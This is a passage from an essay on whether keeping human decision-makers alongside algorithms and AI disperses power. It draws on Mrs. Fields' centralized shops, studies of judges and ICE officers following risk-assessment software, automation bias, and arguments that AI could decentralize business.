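Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose shop managers carried out a central computer's plan, owned all 350 of its shops in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. Each shop had a computer that connected by modem to headquarters in Utah. Managers spent about five minutes of every hour using the computer, plus 20 minutes before and after work, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc*.

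Debbi Fields believed that rivals could copy her cookies but not the atmosphere of "love and caring" in her shops. She kept the people who created that atmosphere but took away most of their decisions. Customers who liked being served by a friendly person had no reason to object, and probably no way of knowing. In the model's terms, the managers had a low α, because a manager who quit would not have taken the shop or the software with her.

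The company lost $19 million in 1988, and in 1993 its lenders took almost 80% of it in exchange for writing off debt. According to the encyclopedia entry, the causes were overexpansion, a recession and Fields's insistence on hands-on control instead of franchising. Central control can evidently hurt a business, but customers' liking for human staff did not stop the company from centralizing.

### Do officials follow the machine?

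Governments often promise that a human will oversee an algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials can use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Green argues that stricter policies fail too, because people are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Explanations can make people trust mistaken advice more, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. London police who reviewed matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as the matches were correct.

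The human may also end up taking the blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". Yet police leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have rejected the match, but they had no control over whether their department used the system.

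Judges behave differently. Green reports that American judges regularly reject algorithmic advice, often by detaining people the program would release, and that they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. He counts this as another failure of human oversight because he is asking whether oversight improves decisions. But a judge who ignores good advice is still making her own decision, so the same evidence suggests that judges keep power dispersed.

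Newer research also finds that judges don't defer much to programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of these programs and finds modest effects at most and no sign of over-reliance. In one study, the program's influence declined over time. In the first randomized trial of such a program in a real court, with 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but they may have already agreed with it in most of those cases. Their error rates were not detectably different with and without the program, which suggests it didn't change much.

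Human independence can make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that most of the bail judges it studied did no better than random when they overrode an algorithm. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024), which analysed a randomized trial, found that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made cash bail decisions less accurate. The language model it tested was much weaker than current ones, so this isn't good evidence about what AI could do now.

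Judges can also ignore a tool. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges and eight other people who worked in or around the courts about a new sentencing tool. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and interviewees called it "useless" and "a waste of time". But this tool was easy to ignore, because after years of public opposition the state's sentencing commission had cut it back until it only suggested getting more information about defendants with low or high scores. Judges who were interested in such tools may also have been more likely to agree to an interview.

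Most of this evidence comes from crude programs. Many of them add up points for things like age and past convictions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one in use that relied on machine learning. A judge who disregards a score may find it harder to reject a well-argued draft ruling, especially from an AI that is usually right.

Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A judge who can sign an AI's draft in a minute but needs an afternoon to write her own faces the same temptation to accept the AI's work in every case.

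### One change, thousands of decisions

In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the software that advises its officers whether to detain immigrants. The software had been able to recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but after the change it never recommended release. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) found that the share of decisions ending in release fell from around 10% to around 5%.

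ICE officers kept their formal authority throughout. "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers," a spokesman said in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. But supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the software's advice.

Before the change, the officers had rejected well over half of the software's recommendations to release someone but almost none of those to detain, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an extract from Hausman's article. They may have felt free to disagree only in the direction they thought the agency preferred. If so, a high rate of disagreement with the software isn't enough to show that officials are independent.

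ICE also changed how the software predicted risk, so Hausman's study can't isolate the effect of removing the release recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) avoids this problem by studying bail in Kentucky. Judges there could already see a program's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation against money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk, but not for high-risk defendants. The method for calculating risk stayed the same.

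Albright estimates that the recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, after accounting for judges who hadn't been looking at the predictions before. The recommendation gave judges no new information about these defendants. A likely explanation is that if a judge follows it and the defendant then commits a crime, whoever designed the policy takes part of the blame.

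The office that writes the recommendations can influence every courtroom at once, even if every judge is free to reject them. Kentucky officials had to set the cut-off between moderate and high risk, and a different cut-off would have changed the recommendations for many defendants. ICE likewise made detention more common without taking the final decision away from any officer.

Judges may be more vulnerable to pressure when their jobs are at risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, when refusing a recommendation was riskier for them, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, even though their power to refuse had not changed. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

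### What makes a human independent

A decision-maker disperses power only if she can reject the system's advice without asking permission and keep her job afterwards. Judges with secure tenure can do both. The ICE officers could not count on being able to reject the advice, because their supervisors could reverse their decisions. A therapist's licence may give her professional grounds to refuse an instruction, but she may not be able to risk refusing if the chain controls her schedule and her access to clients.

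She also needs to form her own view of the case. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that a system can change what someone pays attention to, and how confident and responsible she feels, while leaving her formally in charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having people record a judgment before they see the machine's, and giving them few enough cases that they have time to think. It also suggests checking a sample of the cases where they agreed with the machine, to see whether they were rubber-stamping.

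A duty to give reasons can help keep decisions dispersed, because it makes a judge think about the case and lets a higher court correct her without handing the decision to whoever runs the program. But the duty has to cover agreement with the machine as well as disagreement. If an intake clinician must write a page whenever she rejects the software's choice, and nothing when she accepts it, the duty will push her to accept.

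For decisions to stay dispersed, judges also have to keep their skills. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, present a model in which people put less effort into learning as AI's advice gets better. If the advice is accurate enough, and people respond strongly enough, the general knowledge they share eventually disappears. This is a theoretical result and hasn't been observed in any court. But if judges stopped learning how to sentence without AI, they could still refuse its advice but would have little basis for deciding when to do so.

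Finally, the decision-makers have to be independent of each other. A thousand judges with tenure, time and training could still make nearly the same decisions if they all consulted the same model before deciding. Whoever trained that model would have a lot of influence over sentencing, even though no judge had to follow it.

Where these conditions hold, keeping a human disperses power. Suppose a government wants burglars to serve an extra year and changes the sentencing program instead of asking the legislature to change the law. If court staff only read out the program's results, every burglar sentenced from the next day on gets the extra year. If judges decide, the government has to persuade them one by one. Some will refuse and publish their reasons, and defendants can appeal the sentences given by those who comply.

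The same independence would also slow down good changes, and it allows the large differences in sentences that the 1981 study of federal judges found. Those differences are unfair to defendants, but they show that nobody was controlling all the judges.

### Could AI disperse decisions anyway?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that local people hold the important hidden knowledge and that AI will transfer it to headquarters. Goldfarb replies that AI could also transfer knowledge from headquarters to local people. In a franchise, headquarters often has the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does, and might no longer need the franchise.

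The director of one of the forty clinics might likewise use AI to handle billing, recruitment and compliance, and then leave the chain. In the model, this would raise her α. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on an innovation task. He also points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide logistics and payments while thousands of sellers make their own business decisions.

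The argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI. Goldfarb expects wide access because computers, the internet and mobile phones all became cheap and widespread, and he thinks open models and competition between AI developers would help. If every clinic instead depended on one company's model, that company might gain much of the power that head office had lost.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their argument could favour decentralization if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, but they still expect centralization where local operations depend heavily on each other. In their workshop slides, they respond "maybe" to the idea that AI could strengthen local people as much as the centre, then cite evidence that a single AI agent can outperform a complicated group of agents. That evidence is about how to organise software to complete a task, so it has little bearing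 on whether a clinic director with good software would still need a head office.

If Goldfarb is right, decisions could stay dispersed even if nobody preferred human decision-makers, because each clinic could run its own software. Someone who cares mainly about dispersed power might therefore do better to support competition between AI companies than to insist on keeping a human in every job.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the exceptions to centralization to cover "a smaller and smaller share of the economy" as AI improves. The decline may not be steady, because quick reactions to local information may be especially valuable in turbulent periods, for example. They expect the long-run decline because machines will become faster and more capable, but that doesn't explain why people would stop wanting a human judge.

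If AI makes most other things cheap, human services such as therapy, coaching and live sport could take up a larger share of the economy. But if the therapists work for one chain and follow treatment plans its head office writes, spending on human therapy could grow while fewer people decide what the therapy should be.
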